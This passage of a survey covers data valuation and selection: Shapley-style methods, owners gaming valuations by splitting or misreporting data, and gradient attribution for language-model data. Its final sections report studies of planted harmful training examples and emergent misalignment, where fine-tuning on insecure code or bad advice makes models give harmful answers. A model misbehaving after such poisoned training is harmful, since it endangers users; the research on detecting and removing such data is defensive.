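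The duplicate game shows the difference. Suppose the target set has three equal parts, A, B and C, and that sources 1 and 2 both cover A and B while source 3 covers C. With $\lambda = 1$, the values and totals are:

| Part of the target set | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Sources 1 and 2 | Sources 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
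| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NASH objective | | | | −1.74 | −1.58 |

The plain sums tie, but NASH correctly gives the pair of sources 1 and 3 a higher score. If the sources had separate data, each would cover one part and every pair would get the same NASH score. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because NASH uses a value for each combination of training and target example, instead of one per training example.

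The Shapley linearity axiom means that training examples can be valued separately for each target example without extra training runs. NASH then builds the set greedily, adding whichever example raises the objective most at each step. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples for 5,000 targets took about 53 seconds.

If no value is negative, adding an example helps less as the set grows, and the greedy method is guaranteed to get within a known factor of the best objective value. Harmful examples break this pattern of diminishing returns. On the Wind dataset, Tian and colleagues largely restored it by removing the lowest-valued fifth of the examples, which the greedy method would rarely choose anyway.

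NASH depends on an assumption that Tian and colleagues call "consistent player". For a given target example, each training example must be either helpful, meaning it sometimes corrects the prediction and never spoils it, or harmful, meaning the reverse. A nearest-neighbour classifier with K = 1 satisfies this exactly. Tian and colleagues tested the assumption for logistic regression on the Wind data by sampling 10,000 marginal contributions for every pair of training and target examples. The median training example violated it in 0.025% of the samples, and the worst one in 0.16%.

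These rates are low partly because they include many contributions of zero, which can't violate the assumption. One example among 200 rarely changes a prediction. If a prediction changes three times in a typical random order, only 1.5% of the contributions are nonzero, and a violation rate of 0.025% across all contributions would be about one in sixty of the nonzero ones, which is still a small share.

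Under the assumption, Tian and colleagues prove that, except with a small probability, a target's prediction is right when its sum of values exceeds some threshold and wrong otherwise. Their bound on that probability is weaker than they report. They give an error of about 0.4% for choosing 400 examples from 2,000, but their formula gives about 50% with their stated numbers. The support for the threshold therefore comes from their measurements on a single target example, where a threshold on the sum separated right predictions from wrong ones well.

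In the main experiments, which included logistic regression on three datasets and fine-tuning BERT and Llama-2-7B, NASH did better than both random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every set size. It kept its lead when Tian and colleagues flipped labels, although ordinary Shapley selection improved as the noise grew. NASH also improved selection with the Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values. Combining the target examples' values linearly, which is the same as ordinary top-$k$ selection, did worse than using any of the three curves tested.

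Tian and colleagues report these gains as accuracy on validation data, the same kind of data that guides the selection. NASH selects examples to correct the remaining wrong predictions on the validation set, so reusing that set can benefit NASH more than random selection.

### Selection as a sequence of decisions

In *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat selection as a series of choices, in which the benefit of each example depends on those already chosen. They look for the order of examples that gives the highest average utility over all set sizes. In the duplicate game, the order 1, 3, 2 gives scores of 2/3, 1 and 1, an average of 8/9, while the order 1, 2, 3 averages 7/9. All the sources have the same Shapley value, so ranking by Shapley value doesn't distinguish between the two orders.

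Dynamic programming finds the best order exactly by working backwards from the full dataset. If $V(S)$ is the highest total utility still obtainable after choosing $S$, then

$$V(S) = \max_{a \notin S}\left[U(S\cup\{a\}) + V(S\cup\{a\})\right]$$

This requires the utility of every subset, so it is feasible only for very small datasets. Chi and colleagues say that ranking by Shapley value simplifies this calculation in two ways. It replaces the true utility with a sum of one number per example, and it always takes the example with the largest immediate gain, without looking ahead. In such a sum, an example's gain doesn't depend on which examples were already chosen, so choosing one step at a time is the same as sorting by value.

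For any semivalue, the $k$ highest-valued examples achieve at least $(1-c)^2$ of the best possible utility, where the curvature $c$ measures how much an example's contribution can shrink between an empty dataset and a full one. The curvature is 0 if no contribution shrinks and 1 if some example ends up adding nothing. The bound is 64% when $c = 0.2$, but it guarantees nothing in the duplicate game, where $c = 1$.

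The bound assumes that adding data never lowers the utility and that an example's contribution only shrinks as data is added. These assumptions rule out mislabelled examples, where selection by Shapley value works best. Chi and colleagues consider the bound more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success.

To measure the loss directly, they computed the exact best order for training sets of 20 examples from eight datasets and compared it with nine existing approaches, including random selection. The best of these fell short of the optimum by 8.4% to 23.8% in average accuracy. Data Shapley was the best existing approach on three datasets, and random selection was the best on one. A good order can help a lot with sets this small, so the gaps may be smaller for thousands of examples.

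For larger datasets, Chi and colleagues replace the sum of values with a coverage score. They link a training example to a target example if the two have the same label and lie within a chosen distance of each other. A set's score is the share of target examples linked to at least one of its members. A second example linked to the same targets doesn't raise the score, so the score accounts for redundancy. They choose the distance at which the score best matches measured utilities on random subsets, then select examples greedily.

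The coverage score predicted utilities on new subsets with a mean squared error of 0.019, compared with 0.089 for a fitted sum of weights and 2.401 for a sum of Shapley values. The 2.401 figure is implausibly large for accuracies between 0 and 1 and probably reflects noisy Shapley estimates, since each method had only about 1,000 training runs. Coverage had a smaller advantage in selection. With 500 candidates, it averaged 82.8% accuracy over the eight datasets and Data Shapley averaged 82.0%, while random selection came second on three of them. Coverage also gained about a point over random selection when choosing instructions for a language model.

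### Covering every kind of case

Redundancy can make Shapley selection no better than chance, even when all the data are clean. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, show this in a model where the data fall into equal groups and one example is enough to learn each group. Suppose the hospital has ten kinds of patient, with 100 records of each, and can train on only ten records. A record adds something only if it is the first of its kind to arrive, which happens in 1 of every 100 orderings, so all the records have the same Shapley value. Their leave-one-out values are all zero. Ranking by either value therefore amounts to choosing at random, and ten random records cover about 6.5 of the ten kinds on average. A greedy method that looks for uncovered kinds covers all ten.

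If the groups are unequal in size, choosing the top-ranked records can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose each kind of patient makes up a tenth of the target patients, but one kind has only 20 training records, fewer than any other kind. Each of those records comes first among its kind in one out of 20 orderings, so these records have the highest values, and the top ten all describe the same kind of patient.

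In an experiment with ten groups and ten picks, choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups on average, while the greedy method covered 9.7. Real data only partly fit the model. Bai and Zhi found that between 46% and 74% of the variation in the target was constant within the groups they identified from the network's internal features. But a classifier was right on at most 5% of the test examples from classes with no selected examples.

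The practical advice depends on whether the labels identify the groups. If they do, taking the top-valued examples from each class separately restores most of the missing coverage, and this matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard image tasks. If the labels are too broad, the selection also has to spread across the groups within each label. On CIFAR-100 with only broad labels, spreading the selection this way gave 41.9% accuracy on the detailed classes, compared with 24.0% for balancing the broad labels and keeping the most typical images.

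Both remedies fail when the network's features don't separate the groups that matter. Bai and Zhi found this on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Spreading the selection across the features did not ensure that it included the unusual combinations of bird and background. Coverage also doesn't help when example quality varies independently of group. A selection that covers every kind of patient can still include a mislabelled record for each one.

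## Valuing whole datasets

Many decisions about data concern whole datasets. A company that licenses a text collection pays one price for all of it, and a hospital that joins a shared project usually contributes all its records or none. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (Zeng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which sellers show only a small preview before the sale, so a buyer could not pick out single examples. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of online retailers that each see only part of what people browse and buy. The retailers can train a better model together than any could alone, but they then have to agree on how much each contributed.

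The same Shapley formula can value whole datasets. Each source becomes a player, as in the duplicate game, and the model trains on the pooled data of each group of sources. This takes less compute than valuing individual records because there are fewer players. Twenty-two hospitals form about 4.2 million groups, however many records each hospital holds.

### Source values and record values

A source's value need not equal the sum of its records' values. Suppose hospital A has two records and hospital B has one, and the model's score depends only on the number of records: 0 with none, 0.6 with one, 0.8 with two and 0.9 with three. The three records are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3, and A's two records sum to 0.6. If each hospital is instead valued as a single unit, A's Shapley value is 0.55.

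| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of record values | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Value as a single source | 0.55 | 0.35 |

When the records are the players, B's record is equally likely to come first, second or last, adding 0.6, 0.2 or 0.1 respectively, for an average of 0.3. When the hospitals are the players, B can no longer come between A's two records, so it adds 0.6 or 0.1 with equal probability, and the average rises to 0.35.

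In their 2019 study, Ghorbani and Zou valued whole data sources, using UK Biobank patients from 22 health centres. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict who would later be diagnosed with colon, skin or breast cancer. The training sets had 3,180, 12,838 and 9,144 patients respectively. They calculated a value for each centre on each task.

The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for colon cancer, so adding its patients tended to make the model worse. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that these patients differ from the general population. Overall, age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer, and diagnosed and undiagnosed patients differed significantly in age (p = 0.0000015). In Nottingham the age difference was not significant (p = 0.14), so a model trained on that centre's patients would learn a weaker link between age and cancer.

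This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The centres averaged about 145 patients each for this task, and a test on so few patients can easily miss a real difference in age. The study also produced 66 values, and the lowest of 66 noisy estimates will often look unusual.

### Splitting a dataset into several accounts

If hospital A opens a second account and puts one record in each, each of the three accounts gets 0.3. A's total rises from 0.55 to 0.60, and B's payment falls from 0.35 to 0.30 although B has changed nothing. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a shell company attack.

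Lee and colleagues prove that, for records drawn from one distribution, splitting a source raises its total value on average if the gain from each extra record falls by less and less. In the example the gains are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, so they fall by 0.4 and then by 0.1. With gains of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 the condition fails, and splitting A would lower its total value from 0.70 to 0.67. They expect the condition to hold in practice because models typically improve more slowly as similar data accumulate.

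To fix this, they add a fifth axiom, faithfulness, to group versions of the four Shapley axioms. It requires that a source's value not depend on how the other owners group their data. They prove that only one value satisfies all five axioms, the sum of the source's record values. If every record is its own source, the axioms give the ordinary Shapley values. If one owner's records are then merged into a single source while the others stay separate, faithfulness keeps the separate records' values the same. Efficiency gives the merged source whatever is left, which is the sum of its own records' values.

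This makes the number of players large again. Lee and colleagues reduce the computation by estimating the sum directly. For most subset sizes, their algorithm draws a random subset, scores it once with one of the source's records added and once with another owner's record added instead, and averages the differences. For a source that holds a fixed share of $n$ records, the number of training runs grows slightly faster than $n$, whereas estimating each record's value separately and summing the estimates takes on the order of $n^2$ runs.

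In one test they fine-tuned an image generator on 30 logos from each of four brands and divided the credit for newly generated logos. After they split the Google and Sprite images into two sources each, source-level values gave each of those brands more credit than Vodafone for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", while the sums of record values stayed about the same. In another test they grouped 442 diabetes patients in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. Source-level values ranked each of the three age groups first under at least one grouping, while the sums always ranked the youngest group first.

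*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows that owners gain even more from splitting their data across accounts when the data are complementary. Suppose two owners' data are worth nothing apart and 1 together, so each owner gets 1/2. If one owner splits its data into two accounts and the model needs both, each of the three accounts gets 1/3, so that owner gets 2/3. With five accounts, it would get 5/6.

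Burnat and Davidson conclude that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also remove the incentive to open more accounts. The example alone proves this, because requiring exact Shapley values already fixes every payment. The remedy of Lee and colleagues is consistent with the theorem because it uses Shapley values for records instead of accounts.

The Banzhaf value is harder to exploit by splitting. In the same example, the owner's total stays at 1/2 with two accounts and falls to 3/8 with three. But the Banzhaf values no longer sum to the model's score. If a buyer rescales them to pay out the full amount, the owner again gets 2/3 by splitting in two.

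### Copying records

Valuing a dataset by adding up its record values does not stop an owner from copying records, because each copy counts as a new player. Lee and colleagues leave this problem open. Burnat and Davidson address it by grouping similar records, keeping one representative of each group, and computing values for the groups. Accounts with records in the same group then share that group's value.

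They tested this with eight simulated owners of 60 examples each and a logistic regression. The table gives the cheating owner's payment as a multiple of its honest payment, averaged over 50 runs:

| What the owner does | Shapley values of accounts | Values of groups of similar records | Values when true ownership is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits into three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Splits and adds copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
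| Splits and adds slightly altered copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping removes the gain from copying data but not the gain from splitting it between accounts, because nothing in the records shows that two accounts have the same owner. Detecting shared ownership would require evidence about the accounts themselves, such as identity checks.

The similarity threshold matters too. When Burnat and Davidson set it too low, the method grouped records from unrelated owners, and a plain split paid 1.84 times the honest amount, more than it paid with no defence. Thresholds of 0.90 and above worked on photographs, while thresholds of 0.90 and below worked on news text.

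### Misreported data

In some joint projects, each owner keeps its own data. Hospitals, for example, can train a shared model by exchanging parameters instead of records. Valuation in such projects depends on each owner using the records the organiser asks for in every retraining. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how an owner can gain by using other data.

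The total Shapley value of an owner's data blocks is a weighted sum of the scores of all the models. A model's weight is positive if the owner's share of that model's training blocks is above its share of all the blocks, and negative if it is below. To raise its total, an owner can therefore use its full dataset where the weight is positive and damage its data where the weight is negative. Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values are also weighted sums of scores, so the same attack can work against them.

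In experiments with three owners, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 139%, 106% and 210% in three kinds of joint training. It raised leave-one-out values by up to 53,000%, partly because the honest values were close to zero. The attack also made data selection worse. In one setting, a model trained on the two highest-valued blocks reached 89.9% accuracy with honest values and 83.5% after the attack.

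Zheng and colleagues prove which linear and efficient values give owners no reason to misreport their data. An owner's value must depend only on models trained on complete datasets, and it must never fall when a model trained with that owner's data scores higher. Their method, Truth-Shapley, computes the Shapley value of each owner's whole dataset, then divides it among the owner's blocks of data with a second Shapley calculation. The proof assumes that each owner believes its real dataset produces the best model it can offer. An owner who could improve the model with borrowed data would still have a reason to misreport.

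The two theorems favor different methods. Summing record values protects against splitting, but it uses models trained on parts of an owner's data, which allows misreporting. Truth-Shapley prevents misreporting but rewards splitting, because it treats each owner as one player. A buyer who holds all the data can safely use the sum, since the owners cannot change their records between retrainings. If the data stay with their owners, source-level values are better, together with checks on who is behind each account.

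### What happens with many sources

Tamine and colleagues work out how one source's Shapley value behaves as the number of sources, $I$, grows. They keep source $i$ fixed and draw the others, whose sizes are bounded, independently from one population. They also assume that the model's score is a smooth function of the pooled data's average feature vector. A feature vector is a list of bounded numbers that describes one record.

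Suppose source $i$ has $n_i$ records and the other sources have $\bar n$ on average. Adding source $i$ to $k$ others moves the pooled average towards the source's own by a fraction of about $n_i/(k\bar n)$. The score then changes by about $n_i c_i/(k\bar n)$, where $c_i$ measures how fast the score rises as the average moves from that of the population towards that of source $i$. The Shapley value averages these changes over all group sizes, which gives the leading term

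$$\Theta_i = \frac{n_i c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{1}{I}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{I-1}\right)$$

For a source of twice the average size with $c_i = 0.1$, the term is 0.0104 with 100 sources and 0.0015 with 1,000.

Tamine and colleagues prove that the average gap between the exact value and this term shrinks in proportion to $1/I$. The term itself shrinks like $\log I / I$, so the relative error falls only like $1/\log I$. Going from 100 sources to 10,000 roughly halves the relative error. Estimators also need smaller absolute errors as the number of sources grows, because an error that would be acceptable with 20 sources may be larger than the value itself with 2,000.

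The assumptions are restrictive. A score that depends only on average features does not change when every source doubles its data in the same mix, whereas real models usually improve with more data. The leading terms also average zero over the population, because a typical source has $c_i$ near zero. By efficiency, the average value must equal the total gain divided by $I$, so the error term contains that average. The leading term therefore describes how an unusual source differs from the others, and a buyer could not use it alone to set a typical payment.

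Tamine and colleagues tested the leading term on synthetic data that met all the assumptions, with up to 3,500 sources and 30 repetitions. They could not compute exact values, so they compared the leading term with three estimators. All three moved closer to it as the number of sources grew, two at about the predicted rate and plain random sampling faster. The researchers had chosen the fixed source and the score function to make $c_i$ large, and they trained no model, so it is unknown how well the leading term matches the exact values on real data.

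### Choosing datasets to adapt a language model

Zeng and colleagues consider a developer who wants to adapt a pretrained language model to one task, such as answering questions in Danish, a stage called post-training. The developer has a small target dataset and a choice of auxiliary datasets, but can see only a preview of each auxiliary dataset.

A simple score for an auxiliary dataset is the dot product of its average gradient $g_i$ with the target gradient $g_{\text{target}}$. This is the first-order in-run value with a dataset in place of an example, and it ignores overlap between datasets. Zeng and colleagues instead look for weights $w_i$ that make the combined gradient of the auxiliary datasets match the target's:

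$$\min_{w}\; \Big\lVert \sum_i w_i g_i - \lambda g_{\text{target}} \Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i |w_i| \le k$$

Here $\lambda$ scales the target gradient, and $k$ is the number of datasets the developer can use. Expanding the square gives a reward for each dataset that aligns with the target and a penalty for each pair of datasets that align with each other. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution. With tens or hundreds of datasets, solving it takes almost no time compared with computing the gradients.

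In the worked example, the target gradient is $(1, 1)$, datasets 1 and 2 both have gradient $(1, 0.1)$, and dataset 3 has gradient $(0, 1)$. The dot products with the target are 1.1, 1.1 and 1, so a developer who can buy two datasets and ranks them by dot product would buy the same data twice. Weighting the three gradients by 1, 0 and 0.9 gives a sum that matches the target exactly, so a developer who used these weights would buy datasets 1 and 3.

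Zeng and colleagues say that the limit on the weights favours such sparse solutions, but it doesn't in this example, because weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 match the target equally well and have the same total. So the method doesn't determine how two sellers of identical data should share the credit. Zeng and colleagues also exclude identical datasets from their guarantee that weights from a preview are close to those from the full data.

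Zeng and colleagues interpret a negative weight as a sign that a dataset is harmful, but a negative weight can also arise because subtracting one dataset's gradient would cancel an unwanted part of another's. Training can't subtract a dataset, so they rank the datasets with positive weights, choose the top $k$, and train on each for the same number of steps.

They tested the weights with gradients and with task vectors, which record how far the parameters move when the model trains on a dataset for several steps. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best number of datasets for each method:

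| Target | Gradient alone | Gradient with weights | Task vector alone | Task vector with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in Thai | 39.2 | 41.6 | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| General questions in Danish | 46.11 | 46.21 | 46.15 | 46.24 |
| General questions in Marathi | 34.47 | 34.58 | 34.49 | 34.60 |

The weights helped in every pair, but the gains were small. The Thai test has 250 questions, so a gain of 2.4 points means six more correct answers. On the Danish test, randomly chosen datasets reached 46.15%, the same score as the task vectors without weights. Picking the best of five set sizes also favours lucky results. DataModel, a baseline that fits a regression to the results of many training runs, scored 45.99% in Danish and 34.52% in Marathi, and took more than 100 times as long.

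A more direct test was to train a model on Danish plus each of the 56 possible sets of three languages out of eight. With the overlap penalty, the rank correlation between predicted and actual benefit rose from −0.17 to −0.13 for gradients and from 0.18 to 0.40 for task vectors. Accounting for overlap therefore helped most when the measure was already somewhat informative, which a single gradient step was not.

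The rankings also carried over to larger models. Zeng and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter model to compute weights for seven instruction datasets, then used those weights to choose training data for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Instruction-following accuracy was 0.4 to 2.0 points higher than with task vectors alone. The advantage over plain gradients disappeared when they computed the scores from 64 examples per auxiliary dataset, or when the target made up only a tenth of each training batch.

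Zeng and colleagues present the weights as a guide to budgeting and tentative pricing, but warn that using them to set prices or exclude datasets without human oversight could mislead.

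## Scoring data for language models against a chosen target

A developer may want a language model to answer questions in Bengali, or to stop giving dangerous advice. The target set for such a goal consists of prompts with example answers, and the target loss measures how badly the model predicts those answers. Retraining a large language model on many subsets of its data is impractical. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that even computing one gradient for every training text takes about as much compute as an epoch of training, which often costs more than $1 million for pretraining. Practical methods therefore compute each gradient once, compress it, and compare it with the gradient of the target loss.

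### Shrinking the gradients

The gradient for a single text takes up 16 GB in a model with eight billion parameters, so nobody can store one for every training text. A random projection can shorten a gradient to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving dot products, but the projection matrix would take up 128 TB.

Choe and colleagues avoid this with LoGra, which uses the same structure as the ghost dot product. In each layer, the gradient is a product of the layer's input $x$ and the output gradient $e$. LoGra projects $x$ and $e$ separately and then multiplies the results. For example, projecting $x = (1,2)$ with $(1,1)$ gives 3, and projecting $e = (3,1)$ with $(1,-1)$ gives 2, so the product is 6. Building the full gradient table first, with entries 3, 1, 6 and 2, and then applying the combined projection gives the same result, $3-1+6-2 = 6$. The matrices now take up about 1 GB.

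LoGra saves the compressed gradients to disk. Scoring the data against a new target then only requires compressing the target's gradient and comparing it with the stored ones, using a compressed Hessian to correct for curvature as influence functions do. Choe and colleagues scored a billion tokens of web text with Llama 3 8B and made about 79,000 comparisons a second, compared with 12 a second for EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of the Hessian that needs the full gradients. The stored gradients took up 3.5 TB. Llama 3 was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, so storing gradients for all of that data at the same rate would take more than 50,000 TB.

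Choe and colleagues could check the scores by retraining only for small image networks and GPT-2. On these models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than plain gradient dot products. For the larger models, they could only check whether the top-ranked texts resembled the model's output, which doesn't show that the texts caused it.

### Choosing instruction data for one skill

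Instruction data pair requests with good responses, and developers fine-tune on them to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, choose the 5% of a large instruction collection that best suits one skill:

1. Fine-tune the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the collection and save a checkpoint after each epoch. This step uses LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, so the gradients have less than 2% of their usual length.
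2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that Adam would make for every example in the collection, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Score each example by the cosine similarity between its update and the average gradient of the target examples, and add up the scores over the checkpoints. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors.
4. If the target has several subtasks, give each example its best score on any of them, then train on the top 5%.

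The collection had about 270,000 examples, and one of the targets had only nine. Across three models and three benchmarks, training on the chosen 5% always beat training on a random 5%, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It beat training on the whole collection in five of the nine comparisons. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one graphics processor, but after that, selecting data for each new target took less than a minute.

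Without the brief fine-tuning in step 1, the chosen data did little better than random data. When Xia and colleagues computed the scores with Llama-2-7B as downloaded, the chosen data gave an average of 46.2 over the three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for random data. Fine-tuning the model first raised the average to 49.3. Zhang and colleagues found this step unnecessary when they scored Wikipedia text with GPT-2. Instruction data may need it because they look less like the text that the downloaded model learned from.

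LESS has the usual weakness of top-$k$ selection, since two copies of an example get equally high scores, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge.

### Gradient length and wording

Most of these methods use cosine similarity because dot products also depend on gradient length, which can be misleading. A response's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, which partly cancel. If the token gradients all had length 1 and pointed in unrelated directions, the average over $n$ tokens would have length $1/\sqrt{n}$. A four-token response would have a gradient of length 0.5 and a 100-token response one of length 0.1, so the short response's dot product would be five times larger even if both gradients were equally well aligned with the target. Xia and colleagues found that dot products did favour short examples and led to markedly worse models.

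Choe and colleagues found the same problem with influence functions, which often ranked unusual texts with very large gradients highest, whatever the target. They corrected for this by scaling down each text's score according to its self-influence.

Normalised scores no longer add up to the total change in the target loss, so they can rank examples but are a poor basis for dividing a payment.

The wording of the target also affects the scores. Gu, Pang and Shen (*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, 2026) wrote five versions of each target set that differed only in wording or formatting, and selected 5% of the training data with each version. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. With LESS, the overlap averaged 48% on Llama-2-7B and 40% on a Qwen model. It was only 23% and 18% on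 HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations.

The remedy ranks data using gradients from the one layer with strong and stable updates across the versions, then combines that ranking with one based on similarity of meaning. This raised the average overlap to 58% and 49%, so rewording still changed much of the selection. Models trained on the selected data beat models trained on random data by 2.1 and 1.0 points.

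### Comparison with random choice and simple baselines

DATE-LM, the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, compares these methods with much simpler ones. In the pretraining test, each method picked 100,000 documents from a million web pages, using a set of passages called LAMBADA as the target. A language model with one billion parameters, saved at an early or a later point in its training, then trained on the chosen documents for 200 updates. The scores are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks, in percent:

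| Method | Compute, relative to random choice | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1 | 46.73 | 49.83 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 1 | 47.49 | 50.26 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 4.3 | 47.54 | 50.23 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 11 | 47.56 | 50.26 |
| MATES | 1.13 | 47.76 | 50.13 |
| Educational-value classifier | 1.07 | 47.73 | 50.63 |

MATES trains a small model to predict how much one update on a document would lower the target loss. The educational-value classifier uses no target and instead rates how instructive a page looks. It gave the best result at the later checkpoint. Repeating a run with another random seed changed the average by up to 0.1, so most differences between the methods are close to noise. Comparing gradients takes 11 times as much compute as BM25 and gives almost the same result.

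Because top-scoring documents tend to be alike, Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the normalised scores before ranking the documents, scaling the noise by a setting called the temperature. If one document scores 1 higher than another, it nearly always ranks ahead at a temperature of 0.1, but only 73% of the time at 1 and 62% at 2. A temperature that was too low or too high could make a method worse than random choice, and gradient-based methods needed more noise at the early checkpoint than at the later one. The table reports each method at the best of four temperatures, which slightly favours them all over random choice, which has no temperature to tune.

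LESS did not beat random selection in the fine-tuning test. Each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to train Llama 3.1 8B for general knowledge, mathematics or logic. LESS scored 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2 respectively, while three random selections averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6. A weighted similarity of internal representations did better than LESS, with 62.4, 59.6 and 66.9. Jiao and colleagues used one checkpoint instead of four, which Xia and colleagues found weakens LESS, but LESS with one checkpoint still beat random selection in the original experiments. The data collection and the model also differed, so the benefit of LESS may depend on how much unsuitable data the collection contains.

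### Resemblance and cause

Attribution has a clearer advantage in finding which texts caused a behaviour. In earlier fact-tracing tests, methods had to find the training texts that state a fact the model knows. BM25 did best because such texts share words with the question.

Jiao and colleagues built a test without this shortcut. They fine-tuned models on facts in which one name consistently replaced another, such as Canada for Italy, and then tried to trace the resulting wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, representation similarity and gradient cosine similarity each placed about 63% of the responsible examples in the top 50, against 31% for BM25. But when they removed each method's top ten examples for each name and retrained, the model still gave the wrong answer 20% of the time with representation similarity and 27% with BM25, compared with only 1% with gradient similarity.

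A similar gap appears with harmful data. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how near the top each method ranked them. A score of 1 is perfect, and chance is below 0.01. They repeated the test after adding safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

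| Method | Ordinary conversations | Safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |

The attribution methods confused refusals with the unsafe examples, a mistake a developer would want to avoid. But in the version without refusals, LESS was better than WildGuard at choosing what to remove. Jiao and colleagues deleted each method's 30 top-ranked examples and retrained. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the models gave fully harmful answers less often after the LESS deletions than after the WildGuard deletions. On one dataset, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 41% without filtering to 23% with LESS and 27% with WildGuard. Filtering made one small model slightly more harmful on one dataset, whichever method chose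 the deletions.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces harmful behaviour through representations instead of parameters. They argue that a parameter gradient spreads one example's effect thinly over billions of numbers, none of which has a clear meaning. For each example, their method joins two vectors from one layer. The first is the representation of the prompt's last token, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient with respect to the representation at the response's first token, which describes how the representation should change to produce that response. The score is the cosine similarity between the joined vectors of the training example and the bad output.

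Li and colleagues planted harmful examples in ordinary instruction data and fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their method ranked the planted examples almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.997 on a measure like the one above. LESS scored between 0.59 and 0.73, and TracIn between 0.12 and 0.26, or between 0.33 and 0.59 with normalised gradients. The ordinary data came from a general instruction collection, so the test resembles the easier DATE-LM setting. In that setting, plain similarity of representations scored 0.989, but adding refusals cut its score to 0.585, so a developer whose data include refusals should not expect near-perfect results.

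### Removing data that make a model unsafe

Some data make a model unsafe without looking dangerous. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether all bad examples contribute equally to misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. Each figure comes from 12 retrainings. Choosing which examples to remove by WildGuard's ratings had less effect, with rates of about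 45% and 47%. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found by retraining that some examples of bad behaviour do more damage than others of the same kind.

A model trained on only the least influential 20% of the examples was still misaligned, so filtering by influence reduces misalignment but doesn't eliminate it. The scores also worked best for the model that produced them and transferred only partly to other models.

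In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to link insecure code to the harmful answers that models give after being fine-tuned on it. They took two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code and used the models' misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming as the target. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matched secure ones by gradient similarity. For the Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.865). For the Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

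Before the fine-tuning, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, so the link appears only once the model is misaligned. Part of the link may arise because the models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. In this experiment, Reddy and colleagues did not retrain the models with any code examples removed, so the result shows a correlation between gradients, not that particular examples caused the harmful answers.

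They did retrain models in a larger experiment with Tulu 3, a popular collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe responses and removed the 20% that aligned best. To save compute, they scored the examples with a small model and used only its last four blocks of layers, which took about an hour on eight graphics processors. Four other models trained on the remaining data were harder to provoke into harmful answers. One kind of automated attack succeeded 37% of the time instead of 48% on a small Qwen model, and 7% instead of 12% on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing data at random, or by a language model's safety ratings, helped less or not at all.

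The gain came with little loss of ability. Scores for mathematics, coding, medicine and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before. But when Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the data, which they tried with only one model, the benefit disappeared.

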